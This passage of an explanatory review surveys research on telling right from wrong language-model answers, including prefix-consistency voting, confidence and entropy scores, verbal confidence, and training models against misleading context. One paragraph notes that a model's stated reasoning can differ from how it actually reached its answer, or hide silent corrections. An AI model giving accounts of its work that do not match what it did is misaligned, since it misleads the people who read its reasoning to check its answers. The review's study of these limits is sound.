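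Zhou and colleagues tested how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across three models and three datasets, the average log-probability of the tokens had an AUROC between 0.545 and 0.806. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, averaged over several tokens, had one between 0.699 and 0.833. The comparison favors the classifiers, because Zhou and colleagues tried several sets of tokens and reported the best. More importantly, the models answered these questions without any added passage, so the results don't show that either method would catch an answer based on a misleading passage.

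### Cutting the reasoning and running it again

A different kind of test checks whether the model reaches the same answer when it redoes part of its reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) let a model finish a chain of thought, cut it after 75% of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. The method treats an answer as more reliable if it returns. It doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it does need a way to continue from partial reasoning.

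The table shows how often the original answer returned, first for right answers and then for wrong ones. The first test covers science and the other three are mathematics competitions.

| Model | FrontierScience-Olympiad | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% / 22.3% | 87.8% / 48.1% | 95.5% / 61.7% | 83.8% / 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% / 14.0% | 78.3% / 29.7% | 87.8% / 42.6% | 82.8% / 39.0% |
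| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% / 24.7% | 80.0% / 40.4% | 74.7% / 38.2% | 75.6% / 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% / 37.5% | 79.3% / 49.6% | 69.5% / 43.2% | 81.2% / 54.7% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% / 26.0% | 74.5% / 32.0% | 77.3% / 26.1% | 76.2% / 24.4% |

Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 cases. Part of this gap could arise even if the first 75% of the chain had no influence. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and each of twelve wrong answers in 5%. A fresh run would then match an earlier right answer 40% of the time and an earlier wrong one 5%.

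Iwase and colleagues use the test to improve majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. Their most selective version gives an answer a weight of 1 if it appears in both runs and one eighth if it appears in only one.

With just two candidate answers, it is easy to see when the weighted vote succeeds. If the answer changes between runs, each candidate gets the same small weight and the votes cancel out. Only answers that return make a difference. Let π be the share of first runs that give the right answer, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. With enough runs, the right answer wins if

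π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

Plain majority voting needs π above 50%. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on the science test, the weighted vote would need only about 25%. This is a rough guide because the rates are averages over many problems, and most problems have more than two candidate answers.

In these measurements, the weighted vote mainly saved computation. Majority voting improves with more answers and then levels off. The weighted vote reached 99% of that improvement with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. Majority voting already benefits when the right answer is the most common one, so this saving suggests that the second run adds some information. However, Nemotron3-30B needed more tokens with the weighted vote on AIME 2025, where a single answer was already right 90% of the time and there was little to gain.

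The same experiments tested the confidence filtering that Fu and colleagues proposed, using weights based on the model's confidence near the end of the chain. This score did well in some cases, with an AUROC of 0.728 for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2026, slightly above the 0.698 for prefix consistency. For Ministral3-14B it ranged from 0.349 to 0.421, and self-certainty was lower still. Values below 0.5 mean that the model's wrong chains tended to be more confident than its right ones, so discarding the least confident chains would tend to remove correct answers. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 cases, but its scores, from 0.537 to 0.801, were far from perfect.

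Gwak and colleagues found that how entropy changes over a chain can be more informative than its average. On AIME 2025, entropy declined towards zero in correct chains but stayed flat, with occasional spikes, in incorrect ones. They had models answer each question five times and chose one chain by various rules. For Qwen3-8B, choosing the chain with the lowest average entropy gave 60% accuracy, below the 67% average across all five chains. Choosing the one with the fewest sudden jumps gave 69%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 7 percentage points is about two problems.

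None of these tests used contradictory input. A misleading statement in the prompt remains there when the model rewrites its reasoning, so the model may give the same wrong answer every time. An error in the part of the reasoning chain that the method keeps may have the same effect. To find out whether an answer depends on one passage, a user would have to remove or replace that passage and check whether the answer changes.

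### What the model says in words

A model can also state that its sources disagree, which would be the most useful warning because it can identify the cause of the uncertainty. But most models rarely did this in Kurfalı and Östling's tests, especially when told to answer with only a name. Zhou and colleagues invited the models to say they didn't know, but only if the sources contained too little information, and a misleading passage seems to contain enough.

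When Iwase and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings hardly separated right from wrong answers to the same problem (AUROC 0.436 to 0.606). Models trained to state calibrated confidence may do better, but Iwase and colleagues did not test any.

People who read a model's reasoning to judge its answer face a similar limit, and if they need to rely on both the steps and the answer, they have to check both. The steps can be wrong even when the answer is correct, because the model may have computed the answer from the question or corrected an error without saying so. Plausible steps are also weak evidence that the answer is correct, since the model may have reached it some other way or reasoned validly from a false passage.

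### Training with corrupted context

Developers can also train models to resist bad input. Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to the prompts of three small models during reinforcement learning, but still rewarded only correct final answers. On tests with wrong answers in the context, this produced higher accuracy than the same training without the added errors. The relative improvement was 43% when the errors came from earlier turns and 60% when they came from the user.

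The averages hide large differences. Qwen2.5-3B originally answered 71.6% of a set of school science questions correctly despite wrong suggestions from the user. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 14.4%, while training with errors raised it to 91.5%, so part of the reported gain comes from the drop under ordinary training. For Qwen3-4B, training with errors made almost no difference on tests of logical reasoning, but it raised accuracy on social reasoning with wrong suggestions from 40.4% to 61.0%.

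Every inserted answer in these tests was wrong, so a model could also have improved by learning to reject whatever the context suggested. A test with both right and wrong suggestions would show whether it had learned to judge them. The gains didn't reliably carry over to conversations in which a model had to correct its own earlier mistakes. Nam and colleagues explain that the training helps a model keep the ability it would have without the bad context, but doesn't help it solve problems it couldn't already solve.

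*Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a small amount of training in models that process both images and text. Explicit misleading cues initially changed the models' answers in more than 67% of cases, and implicit ones in more than 80%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, these rates fell to 7.0% and 32.8%, and accuracy on standard tests improved slightly. The smaller improvement for implicit cues suggests that models more easily learn to resist misleading text that is easier to recognise.

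Resisting a bad context is a different skill from warning about it. In Nam and colleagues' reinforcement learning, a model earned the same reward whether it silently ignored a wrong suggestion or pointed out the contradiction.
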